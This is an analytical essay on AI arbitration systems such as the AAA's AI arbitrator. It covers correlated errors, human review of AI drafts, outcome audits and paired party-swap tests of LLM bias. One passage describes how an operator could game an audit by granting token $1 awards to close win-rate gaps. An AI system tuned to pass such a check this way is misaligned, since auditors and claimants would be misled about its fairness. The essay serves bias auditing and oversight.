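Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by a similar amount, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to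 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. An operator that swaps an accurate model for a less accurate one to gain variety could easily end up with more shared errors.

Having a second model review the first one's reasoning may work better than a vote, but the choice of reviewer matters. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading cues to factual questions, such as a claim that experts favoured a particular answer. With that cue, GPT-4o's review raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 82.8%. When the cue was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o's review made the results slightly worse, but GLM-5's review raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89%. Kimi-K2.5 was the best at resisting several cues when it answered alone, yet it was a poor reviewer. An operator would therefore have to test how well a model reviews, because its accuracy when answering alone is a poor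 predictor.

### Ten people with the same claim

Suppose ten small contractors each have a $10,000 claim against the same property developer, and every claim depends on the same vague sentence in the developer's contract. Each arbitrator has a 40% chance of reading the sentence the contractors' way. If ten independent arbitrators hear the claims, the chance that all ten contractors lose is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If one system with the same 40% chance interprets the sentence for all ten claims, the chance that all ten lose is 60%. On average, four contractors win in either case.

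Real decision-makers fall between these extremes. The beta-binomial, a standard model, gives the chance that all ten lose as the product of (0.6s + i) / (s + i) over the whole numbers i from 0 to 9, where s = 1/ρ − 1 and ρ is the correlation between decisions.

| Correlation between decisions | All ten lose | All ten win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 21% |
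| 1 | 60% | 40% |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which each model voted repeatedly on the same questions, with some randomness in its answers. The beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of the majority vote to within two percentage points. The correlations between votes ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. At those correlations, the chance of all ten contractors losing would be between 37% and 58%. Ten decisions by a system whose answers sometimes vary are therefore much closer to one decision than to ten independent ones.

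The developer can infer little about the other nine awards from the first if independent arbitrators decide the claims, but can predict them almost certainly if one system decides them all. Before any award, each contractor has about a 40% chance of winning $10,000, so each claim is worth about $4,000. If the first contractor wins, the developer knows that each remaining claim is really worth $10,000. Awards are mostly private, so the other nine contractors may still accept $4,000 each. The developer would then pay $46,000 in total instead of $100,000. If the first contractor loses, the developer refuses to settle and pays nothing.

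The developer's expected cost is therefore 40% of $46,000, or $18,400. With independent arbitrators it would be $40,000. The system in this example is unbiased, and the developer saves money only because it knows something the contractors do not. It would save less if the contractors wondered why it had become willing to settle. If the provider published the first award, or one law firm represented several of the contractors, the remaining contractors could hold out for the full $10,000 and most of the saving would disappear.

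Claimants can benefit from the same predictability. A contractor who knows the outcome of the first claim can avoid paying to bring a hopeless one if it failed, or file with confidence if it succeeded.

### The case for one system

With independent arbitrators, four contractors get paid and six do not, although their contracts and claims are identical. That result is hard to defend to the six. A single system would remove the element of chance in who hears a case, which is considerable in brokerage disputes.

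A single system might also be influenced less often by irrelevant considerations. In Posner and Saran's comparison, an officer's character swayed the federal judges but not GPT-4o. The law students who took the same test also ignored it, so people can set such considerations aside too.

The strongest argument for one system is that its operator can correct a mistake once for all later cases. Suppose 100 contractors have the same claim and all should win. The table shows how many wrong decisions to expect.

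| Who decides | Chance of reading the contract correctly | When the mistake is corrected | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 arbitrators | 70% each | Never | 30 |
| One system | 80% | Never | 20 |
| One system | 65% | Never | 35 |
| One system | 65% | After 10 cases | 3.5 |

Even a system less accurate than the arbitrators does far better if someone notices its mistake early. Without a correction, it gets all 100 cases right or all 100 wrong.

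Someone has to notice the mistake, though, and the parties will not report all mistakes equally. A developer that loses ten cases on the same point will see the pattern and complain, but ten contractors who each lose one case may never hear of one another, and the developer has no reason to tell the operator that it should have lost. An operator that relied on complaints would mostly correct mistakes that hurt repeat players, and could make a neutral system favour them over time. Corrections also come too late for people who have already lost, because courts rarely set awards aside for ordinary mistakes.

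One system is a better choice than separate arbitrators if it is more accurate than they are, or if its operator looks for mistakes that favor either side and fixes them quickly. Claimants also need access to earlier awards, or only the company will benefit from the system's predictability. Separate arbitrators are safer when nobody checks the awards for mistakes, because their disagreements show that a question is still open. If one system repeats a mistake in a hundred awards, the mistake could look like settled law.

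### Whether human reviewers change the drafts

The AAA's arbitrators could restore some of this disagreement, because an arbitrator has to sign every award. Suppose the AI's drafts reject all ten contractors, and ten reviewers, one for each draft, each have a 5% chance of overturning it. The overall chance that all ten contractors lose falls from 60% to 36%, or to 6% if each reviewer has a 20% chance. Even infrequent interventions would make a difference, as long as the reviewers acted independently. Early on, the AAA had fewer than ten arbitrators available for these cases, according to two lawyers in Er and colleagues. It now lists seventeen, but the same person could still easily review several of the ten drafts.

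Most research on how judges respond to algorithms concerns risk scores in criminal cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this work in *Man and Machine* and found little sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and the scores made no significant difference to their error rates. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time.

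Overruling an algorithm does not always improve a decision. When Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to be harsher towards black defendants. In another study, some judges did better than the algorithm by making good use of extra information, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed too many people with out-of-state addresses. Reviewers of AI awards could likewise bring back biases that the system had avoided.

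A risk score is also easier to overrule than a draft award. A judge has to make and explain a decision whether or not they agree with the score, but an arbitrator who disagrees with a draft has to replace a finished document and may have to rewrite most of its reasoning. We should therefore expect arbitrators to depart from drafts less often than judges depart from scores.

Debt cases in Los Angeles are a closer parallel. The repeat players there are companies that buy old debts, and only 6% of the people they sue respond. When someone doesn't respond, court staff check the company's paperwork before a judge grants a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted. It found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough to block the judgment entirely and that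 10% should have ended in a judgment for a smaller amount.

Sixty-six law students then reviewed cases like these, some with an AI assistant that checked each legal requirement and quoted the relevant documents. Students with the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

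The assistance also helped the absent debtors. In the 18 reviews where the company had asked for too much, students noticed 61% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. The sample is small, but it shows that AI can help a reviewer catch a repeat player's errors when the opponent is absent.

Students added little to the AI's accuracy. Unaided students were right 78% of the time about whether a company had sued in time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 88% for students using the AI. The AI alone did slightly better than students using it at judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

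The court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have blocked them. Time pressure may explain some of these errors, since court staff spend an average of four minutes on each case, while the students had up to ten. But the students also worked from a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, so the extra time may not explain the difference in results. Worledge and colleagues gave every student the same time limit and the same $100 gift card, so their experiment did not test how less time or different pay would affect reviewers.

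How reviewers are paid could still matter a great deal. If a reviewer gets $1,000 per case, signing a draft after two hours of reading earns $500 an hour, while spending five hours to rewrite it earns $200 an hour. Hourly pay would remove the incentive to sign quickly, but it would also reduce the savings that attract parties to the service. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, two lawyers quoted in Er and colleagues, describe a similar dilemma, in which an arbitrator who does not examine the evidence independently is more likely to miss errors, but one who does may save the parties little time or money.

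Judges behave differently when they choose how to use the AI. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training designed for it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Judges asked the AI to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of requests, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and the training made them more likely to decide first and use the AI to write up their reasons. The AAA's arbitrators receive a draft in every case, so they have less opportunity to decide first.

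The American Arbitration Association announced that arbitrators would revise the AI's results "if needed", but didn't say how often it expected this to be necessary. In January 2026, Richman and Sabbath wrote that the extent of human review was not yet known and might vary between arbitrators. The system had produced no awards by March, so there were no revisions to count yet.

Once there are enough awards, a single revision rate will not be very informative. If arbitrators change 5% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrators may be signing whatever they receive. The AAA could test this by occasionally giving arbitrators a practice case whose draft contains a deliberate mistake and recording how many find it. It could also report changes of wording separately from changes of outcome, and record which side benefited. If arbitrators reversed 20 of 400 drafts and 16 of the reversals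 favoured the party that appeared more often, either the drafts were unfair to repeat players or the arbitrators favoured them. Someone would have to read the files to find out which.

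## Auditing the record of decisions

An outcome audit is a statistical study of the decisions a system has already made. Outsiders can do one without access to the AI system itself if they can get its case records. Researchers have done this for human arbitrators, and the best template is Chandrasekher and Horton's study of four American arbitration providers.

### From case records to an estimate

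An auditor must first decide what counts as a win. The usual rule counts any award of at least $1, so a customer who asked for $10,000 and got $200 is a winner. The auditor should therefore also record the amount recovered as a share of the claim, here 2%. In a debt case, the equivalent is the share of the debt that the customer defeated. Inflated claims distort these shares. A consumer who adds a $1 million demand for punitive damages to a $5,000 claim and wins the full $5,000 appears to have recovered only about 0.5%, so it helps to report the dollar amounts as well.

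Counting each party's appearances mostly means cleaning up names. Chandrasekher and Horton found American Express under several spellings, which their software would have treated as separate companies, so they went through the records line by line. Some providers also listed a case once for every defendant. They merged these entries and used the most experienced defendant's number of appearances.

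They then sorted companies into tiers separately for each provider, with cut-offs at the median, 75th and 90th percentiles of the number of appearances. Wells Fargo was in the low tier at ADR Services, with 7 cases, and in the middle tier at JAMS, with 41. It would make sense for an audit of an AI adjudicator to count a company's cases before the AI separately from its cases before the same provider's human arbitrators, because experience with one may be little use with the other.

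The auditor next chooses which controls to include. The type of dispute, the size of the claim, who filed it and the year are all sensible. Whether to control for the format of the hearing is harder to decide. If a company's contract requires a documents-only procedure and consumers do worse in it, controlling for the format would remove part of the advantage the auditor is trying to measure. It is safest to report the results with and without controls of this kind.

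The auditor can then estimate the gap for each tier:

chance of a consumer win = baseline for one-shot companies + effect of the tier + effects of the controls

The last step is to add a control for each company. A fixed label such as "high tier" then drops out of the calculation, and the auditor can see whether the same company does better when an AI drafts the award. Suppose consumers won 30% of their cases against a bank when people drafted the awards and 24% when an AI did. If the bank's size didn't change, it can't explain the difference.

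### What California makes providers publish

Most of the research relies on a California disclosure law, section 1281.96 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. The table compares what an auditor would need with what the law requires.

| Information | Use in an audit | Published in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's name and earlier appearances | Sorting companies into tiers | Yes, for that provider only |
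| Type of dispute, who filed, hearing format | Controls | Yes, in broad categories |
| Consumer's lawyer and law firm | Control | Yes |
| Company's law firm | Finding newcomers that hired experienced lawyers | No |
| Amounts claimed and awarded | Share recovered | Yes |
| How and when the case ended | Measuring settlement and withdrawal | Yes |
| Settlement payment | Finding good claims that settled cheaply | No |
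| Reasons and evidence | Judging the merits | No |
| Arbitrator's name and fee | Comparing arbitrators | Yes |
| Use of AI, model version, reviewer's changes | Separating AI-drafted awards from others | No |

The section, set out in full in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019), requires providers to publish a searchable report at least every quarter on every consumer, employment and medical arbitration in the preceding five years. The report must place each dispute in one of twelve categories. Employment is a single category, so it doesn't distinguish a discrimination claim from one for unpaid overtime.

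Compliance is good enough for research but uneven. The spreadsheet described in JAMS's *Consumer Case Information* is free to download. Kaiser's records could not be downloaded when Chandrasekher and Horton gathered their data, so their assistants had to collect the cases from its website. Only sixteen of the AAA's 4,570 consumer awards lacked the arbitrator's name. Information on who started a case and how much each side demanded was less reliable, and not all providers supplied it in a usable form. Gaps and ambiguities in the data left an earlier study of 2,175 California cases, published in 2004, with few firm conclusions.

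Old cases also disappear from the reports after five years. Chandrasekher and Horton could go back to 2010 only because a *New York Times* reporter had saved earlier files and sent them copies. Saving the quarterly files now would help researchers compare awards from before and after a provider adopts AI.

The reports do not show whether AI was involved. If an AI system drafted an award and the arbitrator signed it unchanged, it would appear under the arbitrator's name like any other. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA's guidance calls for disclosing AI tools to the parties, but that does not inform an outside auditor.

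A newer California law, which the governor signed on 30 September, does not fill the gap either, because it leaves section 1281.96 unchanged. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and they must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

Senate Bill 574 may leave California, the state with the best-known disclosure law, with no AI-drafted awards to study. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier draft would have kept the AAA's AI arbitrator out of California-based cases. Under the final wording, the AAA could argue that an arbitrator who revises and signs a draft has delegated nothing. A court would have to decide whether that is right, and if the AAA lost, it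 could not use its AI arbitrator to draft awards in those cases.

### How many awards an audit needs

Small gaps take a surprisingly large number of awards to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power and 5% significance. This means that the audit would detect a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five, and would report a gap that does not exist one time in twenty. The number of awards needed in each group is approximately:

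n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Consumers won 33% of the AAA awards in Chandrasekher and Horton's data. If they win at that rate against one-shot companies and 28% of the time against repeat players, the sum in square brackets is 0.2211 + 0.2016, or 0.4227. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,330 awards in each group.

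| Win rates to tell apart | Awards needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 33% and 30% | 3,760 |
| 33% and 28% | 1,330 |
| 33% and 23% | 310 |
| 33% and 12% | 60 |

So a modest audit could detect a drop in win rates as large as the one consumers saw against the heaviest users of arbitration in the older studies, but it could easily miss a five-point drop, which would matter a great deal across thousands of cases.

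No AI adjudicator is known to have decided nearly this many real disputes. The AAA's system had issued no awards by March 2026, when *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try it. If the system had since decided 100 cases, half of them involving repeat players, an audit could reliably detect a fall from 33% only if the rate dropped to about 11% or lower. At 20 awards a month, collecting the 2,660 needed to detect a five-point gap would take eleven years.

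The AAA could audit a larger collection today, the roughly 1,500 construction awards used to train the system. If the awards were split evenly between frequent and infrequent parties, an audit could detect a gap of about seven points. This would at least show whether the awards contained a gap the system could have learned.

### Many cases from one company

All these figures assume that each award is independent evidence, but awards against the same company are not independent. A thousand awards against one lender give a precise win rate for that lender but little evidence about frequent users in general, because the lender may simply keep unusually good records.

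Statisticians adjust for this with the same formula that reduced nine AI models to about two effective votes:

effective awards = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of awards, m is the number per company, and ρ is the correlation between results against the same company. The table shows 1,330 awards spread over different numbers of companies, with ρ = 0.05.

| Companies | Awards per company | Effective awards |
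|---|---|---|
| 266 | 5 | 1,108 |
| 133 | 10 | 917 |
| 10 | 133 | 175 |
| 2 | 665 | 39 |

With ten companies, even a million awards would give the auditor no more information than 10 / 0.05, or 200, independent awards. The auditor needs more companies, but there may not be any more. The top two tiers in the 2015 consumer study contained only six companies.

An AI adjudicator probably makes this worse, because it will tend to interpret a lender's standard contract the same way every time. If ρ rose to 0.3, the ten companies' 1,330 awards would provide only as much information as about 33 independent awards. An auditor who ignored this correlation could mistake the AI's interpretation of a single contract for a general bias toward repeat players.

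### Gaps that mislead and tilts that stay hidden

Settlement alone can produce a gap in win rates. In the earlier example, a company cut claimants' win rate before an unbiased arbitrator from 45% to 22% just by settling most of the strong claims. In the AAA data, only 31% of consumer cases and 13% of employment cases ended in an award, so settlement could have a large effect on win rates there.

The evidence on whether repeat players settle more often is mixed. Chandrasekher and Horton report that, in the Searle study of consumer cases, companies that had registered their details with the AAA settled 71% of the time and the rest 55%. Colvin and Gough found no such difference among employers, and took this as a sign that settlement does not fully explain the gap in win rates. But equal settlement rates are weak evidence for this, because the effect on win rates depends on which claims settle.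 One employer might settle the strongest half of the claims against it, while another settles half roughly at random.

The AAA's AI arbitrator also shows the parties its account of the case before the award. A company that dislikes that account could settle then, so an auditor would want to know exactly when each settlement took place.

Win rates can also fail to reveal a real bias toward repeat players because people stop filing. Suppose 100 customers have claims against a company. Fifty have strong claims with an 80% chance of success, and fifty have weaker ones with a 20% chance. If they all file, on average 50 will win. A new system then cuts the chances to 60% and 5%, and the customers with weaker claims decide filing is no longer worth the trouble. Of the 50 who still file, on average 30 will win. The win rate has risen from 50% to 60%, although every customer's chances are worse and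 20 fewer people win.

The halving of claims is the warning sign here. But the number of filings is a noisy measure, because a single law firm can bring hundreds of cases in a day and then stop. An auditor should count the different law firms and unrepresented people who file, as well as the total number of filings.

Comparing an AI system with human arbitrators, as the AAA's "human parity" test does, can also give false reassurance, because the system would pass even if it gave repeat players the same unearned advantage that human arbitrators give them.

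An even record of wins and losses doesn't prove much either. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, modelled arbitrators who want to avoid a reputation for bias because either side can strike them from a list. If the parties can see past results, an arbitrator who has ruled for several employers in a row has a reason to find for the next employee, even when the employee should lose. Publishing the results helps the parties avoid biased arbitrators but can also make the remaining decisions less accurate.

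An AI adjudicator has no stake in being appointed again, but its operator may want to do well in the next audit. If the operator knew that auditors would count even a $1 award as a win, it could close the gap in win rates by giving small awards to claimants who would otherwise receive nothing. This is another reason to measure the amount recovered and to have someone read a sample of the files.

### Audits of other automated decisions

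Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates the risk of relying on win rates. In October 2013 it began using software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was in effect a repeat player that ran its own adjudicator. Many of the people it accused never answered its questionnaires.

After lawsuits and pressure from federal officials, the agency went back through the cases. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Reviewers had to reopen the files to find these errors. Comparing win rates would not have revealed them, because people who do not respond lose whether or not they are guilty. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the error rate was still very high and the two groups of cases may have differed.

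In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their treatment costs. It predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit against past costs. The researchers also had data on the patients' health. Among patients with the score that automatically put them forward for extra care, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software had learned from past spending, which was a biased benchmark because the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients.

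In an audit of an AI adjudicator, past awards could correspond to past costs, and independent experts' ratings of the claims would correspond to the health data.

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, shows why auditors should choose their measure in advance. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Both findings could be true, because the two groups reoffended at different overall rates.

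The same thing can happen in arbitration. Suppose 30 of 100 claims against repeat players are good, and 60 of 100 claims against one-shot companies are good. Suppose also that a system accepts 80% of good claims and 10% of bad ones, whoever the company is.

| | Against repeat players | Against one-shot companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant win rate | 31% | 52% |
| Good claims accepted | 80% | 80% |
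| Rejected claims that were good | 9% | 25% |

Only the middle row matters for deciding whether an advantage is unearned, and it shows no unearned advantage. The win rates suggest a tilt toward repeat players, while the last row suggests one toward one-shot companies.

### Stronger comparisons

Audits would improve most by including every claim filed, however it ended, and calculating the average amount paid per claim. In the earlier settlement example, that average would fall from $4,500 to $2,700 when claimants accepted low offers, while the win rate stayed at 22%. Auditors can already see how many cases settled or were withdrawn, but only the parties, and perhaps the provider, know the settlement amounts. A regulator could collect these in confidence and publish averages.

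Comparing a provider's decisions before and after it adopts AI controls for differences between companies that stay the same over time. Suppose consumers' win rate was 10 points higher against one-shot companies than against repeat players before adoption, and 17 points higher afterward. At a similar provider that did not adopt AI, the gap grew from 10 points to 12 over the same period. The best estimate of the AI's effect is then the extra five points. That estimate would be wrong if something else changed at the first provider at the same time, such as its rules or the mix of cases. It could also be wrong if the parties have to agree to use the AI, because those who agree may have unusual disputes.

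This design needs a lot of data because the auditor is measuring a change in a gap. With win rates around 30%, detecting a five-point change takes about 2,600 awards in each of four groups (before and after, against each kind of company), or more than 10,000 in total. The AAA's consumer cases produced 4,570 awards in seven years.

Random assignment would give a more trustworthy answer. A provider could ask the parties in each new case to accept either kind of procedure, then randomly assign an AI or a person to draft the award. On average, the two groups would have the same mix of strong and weak claims. The auditor would have to follow every assigned case, including those that later settled, because a company might settle more readily if it knows a person will decide. The trial would need as many awards as the before-and-after comparison and would cover only people willing to take part.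 Mehmood and colleagues' experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges at least shows that a court system can run a large randomised trial of AI.

A provider would need far fewer cases if both an AI and a person drafted an award in every dispute. The human award would bind the parties, and the arbitrator would never see the AI's draft. Because both would decide the same cases, differences in the strength of the claims would cancel out. If the AI and the arbitrator disagreed about who should win in 15% of cases, about 940 disputes with each kind of company would be enough to detect a five-point difference between the AI's gap and the arbitrators' gap. But nobody would be reacting to the AI, so the trial would miss any change in who files, who settles and how companies prepare.

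## Testing a system with altered cases

Outcome audits need real awards, and AI adjudicators have issued few. An auditor who can submit cases to a system can test it without waiting for more awards. In a party-swap test, the auditor submits the same case twice, changing only the identity or status of a party. If a customer wins a refund from an unknown company and loses the identical claim against a famous bank, the strength of the claim can't explain the difference.

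Human arbitrators would remember the first version of the case, but a model can decide the second version with no memory of the first unless the operator has provided it.

### Six ways to alter a case

The first row of the table is the basic test, and the others are variants that look for different causes.

| What the auditor changes | What a difference in results would reveal | What the test misses |
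|---|---|---|
| The company's name, from a known one to an unknown one | A reaction to the name | Other clues to the company's identity |
| Both parties' names, from present to removed | The combined effect of the names | Clues elsewhere in the file |
| The parties' roles, so that each argues the other's side | A preference for one kind of party | Disputes that only one kind of party could bring |
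| The customer's submission, from a layperson's draft to a lawyer's | The effect of presentation | Facts the customer never found |
| The order of the submissions | The effect of coming first or second | Any reaction to who the parties are |
| The contract, from the company's template to neutral wording | Recognition of the template | Other clues, such as the law firm's style |

Being well known is not quite the same as being a repeat player. A company that buys old debts may have thousands of cases although hardly anyone has heard of it, while a famous restaurant chain may never arbitrate. To test the effect of repeat-player status itself, an auditor could compare companies that arbitrate often with equally famous ones that rarely do. The auditor could also invent a company and mention its 400 earlier cases in only one version of the file.

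Swapping the parties' roles works best in disputes between businesses. Suppose a large contractor bills a small one $40,000 for extra work that nobody ordered in writing. In the second version, the small contractor sends the large one the same bill with the same evidence. If only the large contractor gets paid, the system is treating the two kinds of firm differently. An auditor can't swap the roles in most credit-card disputes, because consumers don't issue credit cards.

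The drafting test needs more than two versions. A lawyer's draft will probably do better because AI judges are persuadable, but a lawyer may improve the style, length and legal content all at once. A third version could correct the layperson's writing without adding any law. Length alone can matter. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler text to answers that AI judges were comparing, using general questions rather than legal cases, and measured a verbosity bias of 55% in their smallest model and about 13% in the MiniMax models.

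The order of the submissions matters in every variant, not just the one that tests it. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in the same study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers. An auditor who presented the famous company before the unknown one could easily mistake the effect of order for favouritism.

For the contract test, a lawyer has to confirm that the neutral wording means the same as the company's template. Otherwise the system might be responding to a real difference in the customer's rights.

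### Why pairs need fewer cases

Suppose an auditor tests a system on pairs of consumer disputes, with a known company in one version and an unknown company in the other. In 6% of pairs, the consumer beats the unknown company but loses to the known one. In 2%, the reverse happens. In the remaining 92%, the same side wins both times.

Consumers therefore do four percentage points worse against the known company. If they win 50% of the time against the unknown one, they win 50 − 6 + 2, or 46%, against the known one. With the same 80% power and 5% significance as in an outcome audit, the number of pairs needed is approximately:

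n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the shares of pairs that flip in each direction. With a = 0.06 and b = 0.02, this gives 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.0016, or about 390 pairs, so the paired test needs about 780 decisions. An outcome audit would need about 2,450 awards in each group, or 4,900 in total, to distinguish 50% from 46%.

A paired test needs fewer cases because it cancels out the differences between them. In an outcome audit, some consumers have excellent claims and others have hopeless ones, and this variation can hide a small tilt. In a paired test, a hopeless claim loses in both versions and adds no noise, so the auditor only has to compare the number of flips in each direction. In 390 pairs, about 23 decisions should flip towards the known company and 8 towards the consumer. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about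 1% of the time.

The test needs more pairs if the system sometimes gives different answers to the same file. If randomness adds five percentage points of flips in each direction, the shares become 11% and 7%, and the auditor needs about 880 pairs to detect the same four-point gap. Running some unaltered files twice would show how much of the flipping is random.

The pairs should also come from many different disputes. An auditor who rewrites one gym cancellation dispute 390 times will learn little about how the system treats other disputes.

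Trying many alterations also makes false positives more likely. Six alterations on five types of dispute make 30 tests, and at the 5% significance level one or two would probably show a tilt by chance. Yang and colleagues corrected for this when they compared neighbouring versions of models, and only 2 of their 18 comparisons remained significant.

The software that records the answers can also create a false result. In one of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the program counted any first-round answer it couldn't read as a vote for the first option, and it didn't record how often this happened. If an auditor's program did the same and the company was always the first option, unreadable answers would be counted as wins for the company.

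### Why a clean result on names is not enough

A system can pass the name test and still favour repeat players, because the rest of the file may identify them. Suppose a system has learned to favour a large lender and can identify it from its contract, its law firm's briefs and the account codes in its evidence. The table shows how consumers might do in different versions of the same disputes.

| Version of the file | Consumer win rate |
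|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| Name changed | 40% |
| Name and contract changed | 40% |
| Name, contract, briefs and account codes changed | 50% |

The name test detects no effect, although the system's reaction to the lender puts consumers at a ten-percentage-point disadvantage. Changing the contract as well makes no difference because the system can still identify the lender from the briefs and codes. An auditor who changes only one clue at a time could therefore clear a biased system. Auditors should instead replace all the clues first, then restore them one by one if the results change.

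This broader test is harder to interpret because the replacement briefs may be less persuasive than the originals. A lawyer has to check that they make the same arguments equally well. An operator could also make the name test meaningless by deleting the parties' names before the model reads the file. The system would then pass every time, whatever it had learned about the lender's contracts.

### What published tests have found

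Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, changed a company's prestige in an employment-discrimination case. Liu based the case on a real one against Goldman Sachs, altered the details so that models would not recognise it, and asked five models how much compensation the company should pay. The table shows the average amounts, and each version required ten valid answers.

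| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

All five models awarded more against the prestigious company, the opposite of what critics of repeat players would fear. Most of the models fell below the ratio of three that Liu took from earlier research as the human benchmark, so they reacted less strongly than people apparently do.

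The models were not clearly wrong to react. Their answers may reflect the higher salaries a prestigious firm might pay, which would increase the employees' losses, or the larger sum that might be needed to punish a rich company. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. Gemini's answers ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and the highest must have come from the prestigious version, because the ten answers for the other version averaged $24.3 million and so total only $243 million. Without that answer, Gemini's average for the prestigious company would be about $47 million and its ratio about 1.9.

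Liu also varied the status of a person accused of embezzling from patients. DeepSeek gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's. The difference was less than four months for Gemini and the two versions of ChatGPT, and the doctor's sentence was not always the longer one. Claude gave no usable answers.

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case in which the parents were either named Adam and Eve or labelled Parent1 and Parent2. They added one of nine facts about one parent, such as heavy drinking or hidden debts, and asked each model to propose how to divide the children's time. They ran each combination 20 times.

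Some of the gaps were large. When the added fact was repeated violence against the other parent, GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the time if he was Adam and 22% if she was Eve. With neutral labels, the order reversed, at 15% for Parent1 and 5% for Parent2. But the answers varied a great deal between runs, and the researchers call their results preliminary and do not claim to have found the cause.

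Their warnings about the neutral version also apply to arbitration. Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so a model could guess that Parent2 was the mother. Adam or Parent1 always came first, which could have affected the results. Between 9% and 20% of each model's answers were unusable, and if a model fails more often on one version of a case, comparing the remaining answers may be misleading.

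None of these tests measures repeat-player status directly. Finke and Casper tested whether models favour their makers when discussing the news, and Posner and Saran tested whether a defendant's character affects an appeal, but neither pair varied how often a party had appeared in earlier disputes. The tests do show that changing a party's description can greatly change a model's decision, in a direction that is hard to predict.

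### What access each test needs

To run all six alterations, an auditor only needs to be able to submit cases and read the decisions. The AAA's Resolution Simulator comes close to offering this access, but an auditor would need permission to run 780 simulations and would be testing only the AI's drafts.

Testing the underlying OpenAI model would be easier but much less informative, because the AAA's own instructions, examples and handbooks could introduce a bias that the general model lacks or remove one that it has.

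To find the cause of a tilt, an auditor needs access to the full system, including its prompts and any earlier awards it looks up. The auditor could then switch off one part at a time. If the tilt towards a lender disappeared when the system stopped looking up earlier awards, the operator would know what to fix. Full access would also let the auditor use the same model version throughout the test and check whether the system deletes names before reading a file.

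A third group of tests requires the training awards, such as comparing versions of the system built with and without them. The auditor could also check that the test disputes were not among the training cases, since a system might reproduce an award it had already processed.

Testers can learn different things at each level of access. A consumer group that could only submit cases might prove that a tilt exists but not be able to tell whether the operator or the model's builder caused it.

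### Confidentiality, updates and paid auditors

Awards and case files are mostly confidential, so realistic tests are hard to build. A provider could share old files after removing private information, but doing so might also remove the account codes and contract wording that the auditor wants to test. Invented files may lack those details too. An auditor could partly solve this by using companies' published contracts and briefs their lawyers have filed in open court.

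A confidentiality agreement may also prevent the auditor from publishing the test cases. Readers would then have to trust that the two versions of each case were equivalent. Keeping some cases secret is reasonable, because an operator that knew them could adjust its system to pass. A regulator or an independent researcher could inspect those cases privately instead.

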